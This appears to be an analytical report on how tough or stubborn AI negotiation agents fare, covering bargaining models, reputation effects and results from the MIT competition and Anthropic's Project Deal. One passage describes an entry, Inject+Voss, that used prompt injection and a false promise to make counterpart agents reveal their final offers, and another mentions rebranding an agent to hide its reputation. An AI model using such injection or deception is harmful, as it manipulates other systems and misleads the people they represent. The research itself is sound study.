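If stubborn players are common, Sanktjohanser finds either immediate agreement or very long delays. Two stubborn players with incompatible demands never reach a deal, so a player does best either to make a compatible demand or to demand a lot and hope the counterpart is flexible. This case may be the more realistic one. In eBay data that Sanktjohanser cites, a significant share of price negotiations ended without a deal after a delay, which is hard to explain if stubborn players are rare. A market full of stubborn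 agents could work well if vendors happened to settle on an equal split, and very badly if they didn't.

A weaker prediction holds even when the two sides have different expectations. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2012 model by Wolitzky in which a bargainer announces a series of demands and becomes committed to it with some probability z. Against a flexible opponent that responds sensibly to some belief about the bargainer, the bargainer can guarantee itself a share of the surplus equal to 1/(1 − ln z), which is 18% if z is 1% and 30% if z is 10%. To secure this, it starts by demanding that share and raises its demand over time to make up for the delay.

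### Thousands of copies with one record

Unlike a person's refusals, an AI agent's refusals also reveal something about every other copy of the agent. If a vendor's latest release is stubborn, all of its copies are, apart from differences in clients' instructions. A supplier can therefore learn about the copy it is about to face from how other copies behaved.

Suppose a vendor's agent demands 80% of the surplus from every supplier. Each supplier bargains with it once and can see the results of all its previous negotiations. Suppliers initially think there is a 1% chance that the agent is stubborn. A supplier that gives in gets 20% of the surplus. One that insists on half gets 50% if the agent backs down and nothing if it doesn't, so it will insist only if it thinks the agent is at least 40% likely to back down.

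If the agent then holds firm, it has done something the supplier considered at most 60% likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is stubborn rises by a factor of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If that probability starts at 1%, this can happen at most nine times before suppliers no longer have reason to insist on half. The agent loses at most nine deals and gets 80% of the surplus in every later one. Compared with an agent that always takes half, it makes up for nine lost deals over the next 15 deals.

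This is Myerson's argument applied to a series of suppliers instead of a series of offers. Fanning and Wolitzky relate his result to Fudenberg and Levine's more general one, in which a patient player facing a series of short-term opponents does about as well as if it could commit to its best strategy in advance. A vendor whose agent handles thousands of negotiations is the patient player, and small suppliers that each meet the agent once are the short-term opponents.

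The clients whose losses build the reputation don't benefit from it. The first nine get no deal, and each would have been better off if its own agent had backed down. To build the reputation, a vendor would have to stop these clients from overriding the agent. Clients who compare vendors after the reputation is established will see only the good results.

To build the same record as a stubborn agent, a flexible one has to refuse just as consistently. When all the suppliers see the results, it can't hold firm with some and quietly give in to others. Its refusals then cause real impasses too, so its clients fare much the same as if they had used a stubborn agent.

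Language models don't always behave the same way, which makes such a record hard to maintain. A copy that gives in once in 50 negotiations will do so about 20 times in 1,000, and each time suppliers can see that the agent is not completely stubborn. A regular breaking point would be even more damaging, because suppliers that learned that an agent always gives way after 20 rounds could all hold out that long. Fanning and Wolitzky describe another result by Wolitzky, on bargainers that imitate a stubborn type for a long time and then accept anything. If these bargainers are more common than truly stubborn ones, counterparts do better to wait.

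Some suppliers may also refuse to take less than half, no matter what the record shows. As with the greedy agents in the three-type example, demanding 80% is then worthwhile only if more than 62.5% of suppliers will give in. Suppliers also need access to the record, but supplier contracts are usually private. A marketplace could publish results, or a vendor whose agents represent suppliers could pool what those agents learn.

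In the second case, both vendors have reputations to protect. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that this is very different from a contest in which only one side can build a reputation, because either side now effectively admits defeat by showing flexibility. A vendor that gave in once to a large rival would weaken its position in thousands of later negotiations, so both vendors have reason to hold out longer than they would over a single deal.

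A stronger reputation for stubbornness can also get a vendor's clients a larger share without a contest of waiting. In a variant by Kambe that Fanning and Wolitzky discuss, bargainers choose their demands before they know whether they will be able to back down. They choose compatible demands that would lead to a tie in the contest, so they agree immediately. If the bargainers are equally patient and each has a 1% chance of being unable to back down, each gets half of the surplus. If the chance is instead 10% for one vendor's agents and 1% for the other's, the first vendor's clients get two-thirds.

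## What a failed negotiation costs

In the packaging firm's trial, the stubborn agent would come out $600 ahead of the easygoing one if it closed 74 deals out of 100 instead of 70. That comparison counts a failed negotiation as a gain of zero. The stubborn agent fails 21 more times than the easygoing one, so if each failure cost the firm $29 in delays and extra work, the $600 lead would disappear.

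### The parts of the loss

Negotiators call their best fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and *PieArena* (2026), a ranking of AI negotiators, uses the same term. Reaching that fallback can take time and effort, and the failed negotiation may damage a relationship. The packaging firm's limit of $9,000 might consist of a rival's price of $8,700, $150 for a day of idle machines, $50 for staff time to arrange the new order, and $100 for the worse terms the first supplier will probably offer next year.

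An agent given only the rival's price will refuse to pay more than $8,700, which gives it a toughness of $300. Some agents will be tough by accident in this way, because a firm can easily give its agent a list of quotes but may never have worked out what offending a supplier costs.

The cost of a failed negotiation includes the effort still ahead, but not the hours the firm has already spent on the talks. The firm cannot recover those hours with or without a deal, so they are no reason to accept bad terms.

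Delay reduces the value of successful negotiations too. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times, and each extra round reduced the value of a deal. Nearly all the negotiations succeeded, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, whereas fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since agents that exchange offers within seconds may lose much less by waiting.

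A client can also instruct its agent to act more patient than the client is. Such an agent is tough because it turns down early offers that its client would accept to avoid waiting. In these experiments, each agent knew the other's patience setting, and these settings explained 90% of the differences in the split that the experimental design produced.

### Why a larger share gives a side more to lose

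In Rasmusen's game, each side picks a toughness that raises both its share and the risk of a breakdown. A side that gets slightly tougher loses, on average, the added risk multiplied by its share. Suppose one side picks 4 and the other 2, so they get two-thirds and one-third of the surplus, and half of their negotiations fail. If either side adds 0.1 to its toughness, the risk of failure rises by 0.8 percentage points. The tougher side would lose an average of 0.56% of the surplus from the added risk and gain only 0.28% from its larger share. The softer side would lose 0.28% and gain 0.56%. The tougher side therefore does better by easing off, and the softer side by getting tougher, until both are at 3.

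Fear of failure thus pushes the two sides toward equal shares, and a fallback weakens that fear. Suppose the two sides have $1,000 to divide, and one of them can get $500 elsewhere. Rasmusen shows that if this side's fallback is a fraction z of the total, its share of a completed deal is 1/(2 − z), which here is two-thirds, or about $667. It would get $750 if the two sides divided the remaining $500 equally. It also bargains much harder than it would without the fallback, with a toughness of 5.3 against the other side's 2.7, and two-thirds of the negotiations fail as a result.

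In another version of the game, the two sides start a new round whenever talks break down. If waiting a round costs them about 1% of the deal's value, both raise their toughness to about 5.5. At that level, 91% of rounds fail and a deal takes 11 rounds on average. Yet each side can expect 45% of the surplus, compared with 25% when a failure is final. If waiting a round costs about 10%, each can expect 38%.

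Faster agents would therefore lose less in this game, even though they fail more often. In waiting contests between agents that might be stubborn, though, they would hold out for more rounds and lose as much as before.

### A loss from every failure

In the price example, failure has so far cost the two sides only the missed deal. Now suppose that each side also loses an amount c whenever they fail to agree. A seller with toughness t facing straightforward buyers fails in t% of its negotiations, so its average earnings fall by ct/100. Its best toughness is then

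t = (100 − 2c) / 3

When both sides can be tough, selection leads each to a toughness of 25 − c/2.

| Loss to each side from a failure (c) | Best toughness for a lone tough seller | Toughness when both sides are tough | Negotiations that end in impasse | Each side earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 25 | 50% | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 30% | 16.75 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 5 | 10% | 20.75 |
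| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25 |

The table still measures toughness from the seller's cost of 0 and the buyer's value. A seller that loses 20 when a negotiation fails would prefer a price of −19 to no deal, but no buyer in this example needs a price that low.

Toughness disappears when a failed negotiation costs each side an extra 50, which is also the average surplus. A smaller cost can leave both sides worse off than no extra cost. At a cost of 20, for example, each side gains 4 from the additional deals but loses 6 from the remaining failures. Both sides do worst at a cost of about 16.7, and they earn more than they would with no extra cost only when the cost exceeds 33.3.

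A marketplace could charge both sides a fee of 20 for each failed negotiation and divide the proceeds equally among all its clients. Agents would have the same reason to be less tough as when the money is wasted, but clients would average 22.75 instead of 16.75. However, the fee would also punish agents for walking away when they should. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, one scenario in ten has no acceptable deal, so an agent serves its user only by walking away.

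### A fallback for one side

Suppose instead that the seller has a fallback worth d, perhaps a standing offer from a dealer. Its best limit rises to

(100 + 2d) / 3

but only the part above d is toughness. With a fallback of 40, the best limit is 60. A straightforward seller would stop at 40, because selling for less would be worse than going to the dealer. It would average 49, including the negotiations after which it goes to the dealer, while the tough seller averages 52. The advantage is 3, compared with 8.3 for a seller without a fallback.

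A better fallback therefore makes a seller's agent demand a higher price, but it also reduces what the agent can gain by being tough. The tough seller still turns down a third of the buyers it could have sold to profitably, regardless of how much its fallback is worth.

This matters to a vendor that uses one agent for many clients. If its first clients have fallbacks worth 70, the agent that earns the most for them refuses to sell at any price to a buyer whose value is below 80. A client without a fallback would average 17 with this agent and 25 with a straightforward one.

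### When the next counterpart is seconds away

Software can give almost every client this kind of fallback, because an agent that fails with one counterpart can contact another at once. Suppose the seller in the price example can find a new buyer after each failure at a cost of 1. The chance to move on is then worth 82.7, and the seller's best limit is 88.5. With that limit, the seller fails to reach a deal with 88% of buyers and negotiates with almost nine for each sale.

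The seller's toughness is only 5.8, though a log of these negotiations would make it look extremely stubborn. Most of the buyers it turned away had values below 82.7, so it was right to try someone else. A straightforward seller would average 81 in the same market, compared with 83.7 for the tough one. Low retry costs therefore lead to many failed negotiations but give tough sellers only a small advantage.

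The seller's fallback of moving on to another buyer is worth less when the other buyers are tough too. It is worth 57.7 if they all have a toughness of 25, and 32.7 if they all have a toughness of 50. A buyer with a toughness of 25 never acts as if the good were worth more than 75, so a seller that kept its old limit of 88.5 would never sell anything. An agent that learned its limits from easygoing counterparts can therefore be far too tough if it keeps those limits when counterparts get tougher.

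The calculation also leaves out the buyer's option to go elsewhere. A buyer that can reach ten other sellers won't pay 80 if one of them will take 30, however firmly the first seller holds out. In freight and some other markets, buyers and sellers may find better partners even after they agree to a deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) simulates such a market in a tournament. Agents first bargain in pairs, and a matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead. The procedure can discard an agreed deal in favor of a better one, so an agent has to get a good price and still be a partner others want.

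### Counterparts that refuse to deal

Tests of AI negotiators now often let the counterpart walk out. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the counterpart leaves if, from the fifth turn on, the agent twice in a row asks for far more than the counterpart could accept. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online shop, suppliers may leave in the second half of the talks if an offer is below their secret minimum. One supplier asks ¥149.81 for an item but would accept ¥101.27, and the agent can resell the item for about ¥199.75. If the agent keeps offering ¥95 to save another ¥6, it may lose the ¥98 profit it could have made by buying at the supplier's minimum.

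Counterparts can also refuse to start talks with an agent known for being tough. In the price example, a seller with a toughness of 33.3 earns a third more than a straightforward one, so it still earns more overall if fewer than a quarter of buyers avoid it. Refusals have a stronger effect if they increase with toughness. If each unit of toughness drives away another 1% of buyers, the seller's best toughness falls from 33.3 to about 11. If each unit drives away 2%, a straightforward seller earns the most.

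A buyer who refuses to negotiate with a tough seller gives up an average gain of 11.1, though. Refusing makes sense if a straightforward seller is available, since the buyer gains 25 from that one. Refusals can therefore limit the number of tough sellers while they are rare, but if nearly all sellers become tough, a buyer who avoids one will just meet another.

Tough agents do best when buyers can recognize them during the negotiation but not before it. A buyer who knows a seller's reputation beforehand can go elsewhere, while one who discovers the toughness late in the talks may have no time left to do so and will give in. A vendor whose agent has a bad reputation could try to keep buyers from recognizing it beforehand by releasing the same agent under a new name.

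### Purchases, renewals and job offers

A person who wants a used phone can choose among hundreds of similar ones, and will probably never deal again with a seller who gets annoyed. The buyer loses little if a negotiation fails, so an agent can walk away often. But the seller also has other buyers, which limits how much tough bargaining can gain. Failure matters more with a house or a rare spare part, because the next comparable item may not appear for months.

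Renewing a supplier contract puts more at risk. If each year of the contract is worth $500 to each side, a breakdown that ends the relationship two years early costs each side $1,000, as much as their combined surplus from one year. A loss of that size is enough to remove toughness in the price example, but only if the agent's score includes the later years. A purchasing department that rewards its agent's vendor for this year's price leaves out most of the loss.

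With job offers, one side often has much more to lose than the other. An employer may have a second candidate waiting, while the first candidate may face months without pay. Suppose the seller in the price example is a candidate who loses 20 from each failure, and the buyer is an employer who loses only the deal. Selection then leads to a toughness of 10 for candidates' agents and 30 for employers' agents. About 40% of negotiations fail. Candidates average 7 and employers average 27, more than the 25 employers would get if nobody were tough. When only one side loses more than the deal, the other side can therefore still benefit from stubborn agents after selection has acted on both.

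### How well bargainers use their fallbacks

All these calculations assume that toughness adjusts to how much is lost when talks fail, but selection may not require agents to take much account of that loss. Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining with an Asymmetric Breakdown Point*, studied two sides who take turns making offers. Each rejection risks ending the talks for good, which leaves one side with a fallback and the other with nothing. The strategies are simple machines. Selection favors those that earn more and, when two earn the same, the simpler one.

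If the fallback is worth more than half of the total, any stable strategy must give its owner more than the fallback, but selection does not determine how much more. With a fallback of 70% and little risk of a breakdown after each rejection, the owner might get 75% or 95%, though calculating players would settle on about 85%. If the fallback is worth half or less, a strategy that ignores it and splits the total almost equally can also be stable. Tracking who has the fallback would complicate the strategy without earning more against others that ignore the fallback.

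People respond to their fallbacks in a similar way. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), pairs of students divided £10. Each student first earned a fallback by encoding words at 15p a word, and both knew the two amounts. In theory, each extra £1 of fallback should raise a student's own payoff by 50p and lower the other's by 50p. The table shows the combined size of the two effects as a share of this prediction.

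| | Both fallbacks below half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 27% | 70% |
| Two minutes of free offers | 67% | 82% |

Equal splits seem to explain much of the weak response. When both fallbacks were below £5, about half of all agreements were equal splits. When one fallback was above £5, an equal split would have paid the student who held it less than the fallback, and only about 5% to 8% of agreements were equal. The results were consistent with full use of the fallback, within the margin of error, only when students could exchange offers and one fallback was above £5.

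The students had earned their fallbacks, which might have made them more willing to use them, but the response was also weak in an earlier experiment that drew fallbacks at random. It was about 40% of the predicted size when people made simultaneous demands and 60% when they could make offers freely. Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) concluded in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* that risk aversion could not explain such results but concern for the other person's payoff could. They also describe face-to-face experiments from 1982 in which some people agreed to an equal split even though their own fallback was worth around 80% of the money.

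An agent that made full use of its client's fallback could therefore outscore many human negotiators without being tough. But if the person on the other side insists on an equal split, the agent will have to walk away more often than a human would, and its client needs to be right about what the fallback is worth.

Some AI agents have responded to their fallbacks even less than people do. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 benefited both sides. The researchers varied which side had the advantage of a good fallback and little time pressure. When GPT-4.1-nano had details about the house, its median price was $235,000 whichever side had the advantage. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had the advantage.

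These were small models, well behind the best agents now on sale. But an agent like them would not bargain harder just because a failed negotiation became easy to retry, or concede more because a supplier was hard to replace. Clients would get a tougher or softer agent only if the vendor retrained it or they switched to another.

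## What tests of AI negotiators show

An agent can get better prices through toughness, which loses it some deals, or through skill, which doesn't. To distinguish the two, a test has to measure both prices and how often the agents reach a deal, and the agents have to face the same counterparts with the same fallback options.

### The MIT competition

The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in February 2025 meets these conditions. 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiation agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organizers told each agent to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behavior entirely on its designer's advice. Differences in results therefore came from the instructions and luck.

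In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The designers could then revise their agents after seeing the results. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once on each side, for a total of about 64,000 negotiations in the first round and 116,000 in the final. The version published in 2026, which MIT Sloan describes, covers the same competition, so its findings still concern an old and fairly weak model.

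| Exercise | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Lowest and highest agent | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table (price only) | 75% | 9% and 96% | 7.4 |
| Chair (price only) | 68% | 40% and 86% | 10.4 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 44% and 84% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% and 87% | 19.9 |

In the chair sale, the seller could sell the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could buy a similar one for $120. Any price in between benefited both sides, so all the failures were impasses. If every negotiation had ended in a deal, the average agent would have gained $40 per negotiation. The actual average was about $28, and individual agents ranged from $10 to $49.

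The two contracts covered several issues, and agents could gain by trading concessions on one for concessions on another. Each side got 500 points if there was no deal. A deal was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together in the employment exercise and about 5,500 in the rental exercise. These totals varied little from deal to deal, so the joint result depended mostly on whether the agents reached a deal.

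### Warmth, dominance and results

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant acting friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive or forceful and pushing for one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and the results agreed well with the model's ratings.

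The next table shows the study's estimates of how much an agent's average result changed when its score on one scale rose from 0 to 100 and its other score stayed the same. Parentheses mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, closed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, closed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$12 | −$12 | (−$2) | (+$1) |
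| Chair | +$6 | (−$2) | +$6 | +$8 |
| Employment contract | +223 points | −66 points | (+52 points) | +56 points |
| Rental contract | +452 points | −179 points | (−33 points) | (+20 points) |

Warm agents earned more in every exercise because they closed more deals. In the chair sale, the estimates imply that an agent with average dominance would close about 56% of its negotiations if its warmth were 0 and about 78% if it were 100. In three of the four exercises, warm agents got somewhat worse terms on the deals they closed. They may have conceded more to the same counterparts, or the difference may come from the deals they reached with difficult counterparts with whom other agents failed to agree.

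Dominance clearly raised earnings only in the chair sale, where it added as much as warmth did. An agent that scored 100 on both traits would average about $31 there, compared with $19 for an agent that scored 0 on both. Dominance made no measurable difference to earnings in the table sale, which was also a negotiation over a single price, or to average earnings under either contract.

In the competition's main analysis, an agent's dominance had no significant effect on its chance of a deal in any of the four exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that impasses limited dominant agents' success, and Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports the same about aggressive agents, but the competition gives this only weak support. Conversations were about four messages longer at the top of the dominance scale than at the bottom, and longer conversations failed more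 often. The clearest sign of lost deals comes from a further analysis of the table sale that included both sides' scores, in which a more dominant counterpart made a deal less likely.

In the chair sale, dominance looks more like skill than toughness. An agent with a dominance of 100 got better deals than one with a dominance of 0 and seems to have closed no fewer of them. Its deal rate could have been 13 percentage points lower than the other agent's and it would still have earned as much.

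Warmth also helped the other side, and by more than it helped the warm agent's client. In the table sale, 100 more points of warmth gained the agent's own side about $12 and its counterpart about $27. Under the rental contract, the gains were about 450 and 650 points, respectively. Selection by results rewards a vendor only for its own client's gain, but that gain was enough to favor warm agents here. Such selection does not favor the fair agents in Ellingsen's model, because they protect the whole market at their own clients' expense.

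All these figures are correlations. Nobody assigned warmth or dominance to the agents at random, and designers who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The two scores also account for only about 12% of the lasting differences between agents in the chair sale, according to a rough calculation from the published results. The rest came from other features of the instructions.

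### Why dominance is a poor measure of toughness

GPT-4.5 rated the text of the instructions, but an agent's toughness depends on which offers it turns down. The raters' description of dominance included setting a strong opening price and using a good fallback. Both can improve a client's terms without making the agent refuse any offer the client would want.

Transcripts of chair sales show that a highly dominant agent can lose a profitable sale. The ruthless agent, The Art of the Deal, got a dominance score of 100. As a seller, it turned down $125 and insisted on $140, although its only alternative was selling to the store for $40. That is a toughness of $100, more than the entire surplus of $80. The buyer left for the store, and the seller got $85 less than it had been offered.

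An even tougher agent got a dominance score of 0. Its designer had written only "Be the worst negotiator possible", and the agent refused to sell the chair for less than $200. It looked extremely stubborn to the buyer, but it was following an instruction to fail. An agent can thus be stubborn through incompetence, and a study that sorts agents by style will class it as meek.

The buyer facing the ruthless agent also made a mistake by offering $125 for a chair it could have bought at the store for $120. In another transcript, a buyer paid $126. A seller can gain by holding out for more than the buyer would pay elsewhere if some buyers fail to account for that alternative. Where toughness worked against GPT-4o-mini for this reason, it would stop working against a model that accounted for the store's price.

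An agent can also be warm in tone and still bargain hard. The agent that sold the chair for $126, Therapist 2.0, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, but also to open with an extreme price, never reveal its fallback and use whatever the other side let slip. It complimented the buyer, asked about the living room and came down in small steps from $150. MIT Sloan reports that it did well at closing deals and claiming value, and that its counterparts rated it well.

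An agent called Mr. Nice Guy was just as warm but scored only 20 for dominance. It opened at $100 and sold the chair for $80, an exactly equal split. A buyer could not have told the two agents apart by their friendliness at the start. If vendors learn to combine a friendly tone with firm limits, counterparts will find it harder to see that an agent is tough, and tough agents get fewer concessions when their toughness is hidden.

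### The most successful entries

The overall winner, NegoMate, came first in points earned in the two contract exercises, second in counterpart ratings and third in the joint value of its negotiations. Before bargaining, it was required to write out an analysis that ranked its objectives, estimated the other side's priorities, planned its concessions and set a bottom line. It also had to keep this analysis from its counterparts and avoid naming a price first.

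Most of this is skill, but the bottom line could also make the agent tougher. In one chair sale, NegoMate planned to go no lower than $100, which was $60 above the seller's true limit. It sold the chair for exactly $100, so the plan did no harm that time. One transcript can't show how often the agent set such a limit or kept to it, but it does show how careful preparation can make an agent tough without any instruction to be tough, when the agent treats its target as the least it can accept.

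Inject+Voss, the entry that came second in value claimed, used prompt injection, which means slipping an instruction for the other model into an ordinary message. It asked its counterpart to list a first, a second and a final offer, and promised that it would not be able to see the answer. In one chair sale, a buyer that had just offered $100 replied that its final offer was $120. Inject+Voss accepted at once and took the whole surplus.

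Learning the other side's limit is a skill, even when the method is dishonest. But the agent's instructions for when the trick failed were much closer to stubbornness. It was to answer every offer by asking how it was supposed to do that, and to accept only an offer that had stayed the same five times in a row.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% in counterpart ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation damages relationships. But the counterparts were AI agents, and their ratings depended mostly on whether they reached a deal. In the chair sale, ratings averaged about 5.7 after a deal, with very little variation, and about 3.4 after an impasse. A low average rating therefore probably means that many of the agent's negotiations failed. If so, Inject+Voss resembled the stubborn agent that closed 74 deals in the packaging firm's trial. It lost deals but got enough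 from the others to finish near the top.

Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read 228 earlier transcripts and guess how the human negotiators had felt about the negotiations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own. That is fairly strong, but people might still resent a bad deal that an AI agent would rate as highly as a good one.

The organizers told the designers in advance that they would score agents on value claimed, joint value, counterpart ratings and speed. A competition scored on price alone would have drawn different entries and might have had a different winner.

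### How many negotiations a ranking takes

The rankings of the top agents stabilized after about 200 negotiations each. In the final, every agent had 392 negotiations per exercise, so the organizers could be fairly confident about which ones led.

Agents in the middle of the ranking are harder to tell apart. The result of a single chair negotiation typically differed from the average by about $31, since many ended without a deal. After 200 negotiations each, two agents' averages must differ by about $6 before the difference is unlikely to be luck. About two-thirds of the agents were within $5 of the overall average. A ranking can therefore identify an outstanding agent with far fewer negotiations than it needs to show whether the agent in 80th place is better than the one in 100th.

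The agents in the competition were also unusually easy to compare, because they all faced the same opponents, on both sides of the negotiation, with the same fallbacks if they reached no deal. A vendor's clients would have different suppliers and fallbacks, so luck would affect their results more.

### How designers reacted to the first round

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the first and second entries of 157 designers. Between the two rounds, the designers were in much the same position as vendors revising a product after seeing how it compares with its competitors. On average, their second agents were more dominant and less warm than their first. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may have caused this shift.

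After the first round, the designers made their agents less warm and more dominant, though the results gave them no reason to. In the table sale, going from the bottom to the top of the warmth scale was worth $12, and dominance was worth nothing. The designers knew how their own agents had ranked, but the analysis that linked warmth to good results came later. According to Walsh, many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

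If each agent's share of the field had instead grown in line with its earnings from the table sale, the agents in the final would have been warmer. Vendors' beliefs about what works can therefore make agents more aggressive even when friendlier agents earn more, at least until someone works out why.

Some of the dominance that designers added to their agents did help in the chair sale. However, 68% of chair negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 75% for the table. The chair sale also had different details and fewer agents, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the shift toward dominance.

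### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

The agents in the MIT competition used the same model with different instructions. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, the models differed too. Each of the 69 employees who took part had $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone.

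The researchers ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants didn't know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges of goods.

| In favor of Opus over Haiku | Estimated difference | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
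|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |

These price differences are large for a market where the average price was $20 and half of all items sold for $12 or less. Two more deals is also a large difference, since the average person took part in between five and six per market. The estimated price differences cover all 782 deals in the four markets and may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and the Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

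The stronger model, Opus, got both better prices and more deals than Haiku. Toughness alone would have improved prices but reduced the number of deals, so skill is the better explanation. The Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, several buyers competed, and it sold for $65. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike in one market and $65 for it in another.

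Most of the price advantage disappears when everyone has the better model. An Opus seller gained $2.68 per item and an Opus buyer saved $2.45, so two Opus agents would settle on nearly the same price as two Haiku agents. A client who upgrades gains at the expense of those who haven't, and can lose that gain once the others upgrade too. Both sides can benefit from the additional deals, however.

Anthropic compares its findings with 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues, which also links model size to negotiating ability.

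#### Instructions to bargain aggressively

Some employees told their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others asked them to start low and negotiate hard. Claude read the interviews and judged which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers' items were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but neither difference was significant.

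The adjustment for asking prices makes the first result hard to interpret. If the aggressive sellers asked for more because they owned better things, the adjustment was appropriate. But if they were being tough by asking for more than their items were worth to them and sticking to it, the adjustment removed part of the effect that matters here. The adjusted result measures the effect of an aggressive manner, given the same asking price.

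The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive instructions could have had any effect from saving buyers about $3 per item to costing them more than $4 extra, so they might have helped buyers as much as the stronger model did. Their effect on the chance of a sale could be anywhere from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 18. Since people chose their own instructions, aggressive clients may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

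The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept up the act through a series of negotiations. Perhaps a request to negotiate hard changes what an agent writes more than what it accepts. If so, a client who wants a firm agent would do better to give it a strict limit on what it can accept. Anthropic adds that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people instruct their agents affects how well the agents do.

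#### What the clients noticed

After the trading ended, the employees rated the deals from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.2 points out of 7 higher for Opus's deals, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Opus represented 28 people in one of the mixed markets, and Haiku represented them in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same agent's results to rule out chance by the usual standard. The survey therefore shows only that the difference wasn't obvious to them, not that they couldn't notice it at all. Their prices were about an eighth worse with Haiku, and when each deal was made they had no result from another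 agent to compare it with.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and most of the items were cheap. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. A supplier with a contract at risk would have more reason than these volunteers to resist a tough agent and to check how well its own agent had done.

### What changes with newer models

A third of the negotiations in the MIT final failed, although a deal was always possible. Stronger models seem to fail much less often. Feedbagel's *TERMS-Bench* describes a benchmark on which the leading models reach nearly all the available deals but differ in how much of the surplus they get, how well they use hints about the other side, and how accurate their beliefs are. Nearly all the negotiations in Liang and Xu's experiments with supply contracts also succeeded.

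Warmth helped agents in the MIT competition because it prevented impasses. If agents almost always reach a deal, that benefit mostly disappears, and the agent that gets more of the surplus scores higher. Selection could then favor skill or toughness, depending on whether tough agents make impasses common again. A high deal rate among agents that all compromise readily doesn't show what would happen if some of them stopped compromising.

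The psychologist Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other behaves. In the chair sale, both sides could go to a store. A small supplier that depends on one large customer can't leave as easily, so a dominant agent facing such a supplier would risk fewer deals than it did in the competition.

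*PieArena* lets researchers study such questions with recent models. It has them negotiate business-school cases against each other, and it includes more than 25,000 runs by AI agents and 167 sessions with people at an elite business school. According to its title, the best agents now negotiate as well as MBA students. Each case specifies what every outcome is worth to each side, so researchers could compare every offer an agent turned down with that agent's true limit. This would measure toughness directly, rather than by how aggressive the agent sounds.

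### Which predictions the tests have reached

The experiments best support the models' basic premise where one side's firmness was visible. In Liang and Xu's study, each agent knew the other's patience setting, and the more patient side got more of the surplus. Neither the MIT competition nor Project Deal varied what the counterpart could see, so they can't show how much of a tough agent's advantage depends on visibility.

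The prediction that moderate toughness earns the most also remains open. Vaccaro and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results, which can't show a peak at moderate toughness. In their chair sale, every buyer could pay up to $120 without losing anything, so even a seller that refused to go below $110 could reach a deal with every buyer, while in the price example some buyers can't meet a tough seller's limit. A test of the prediction would have to vary how much the buyer values the item from one negotiation to the next.

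Researchers could easily run such a test by giving five copies of the same agent identical instructions except for the lowest price they could accept, then having each copy negotiate with the same mix of buyers. If results varied as much as they did in the chair sale, about 1,650 negotiations per copy would usually be enough to detect a $3 difference in average earnings. The whole test would cost less than $10 with GPT-4o-mini at the prices listed in the study. Newer models cost more, but the test should still be affordable. Telling half of the buyers about the seller's limit would also test the effect of visibility.

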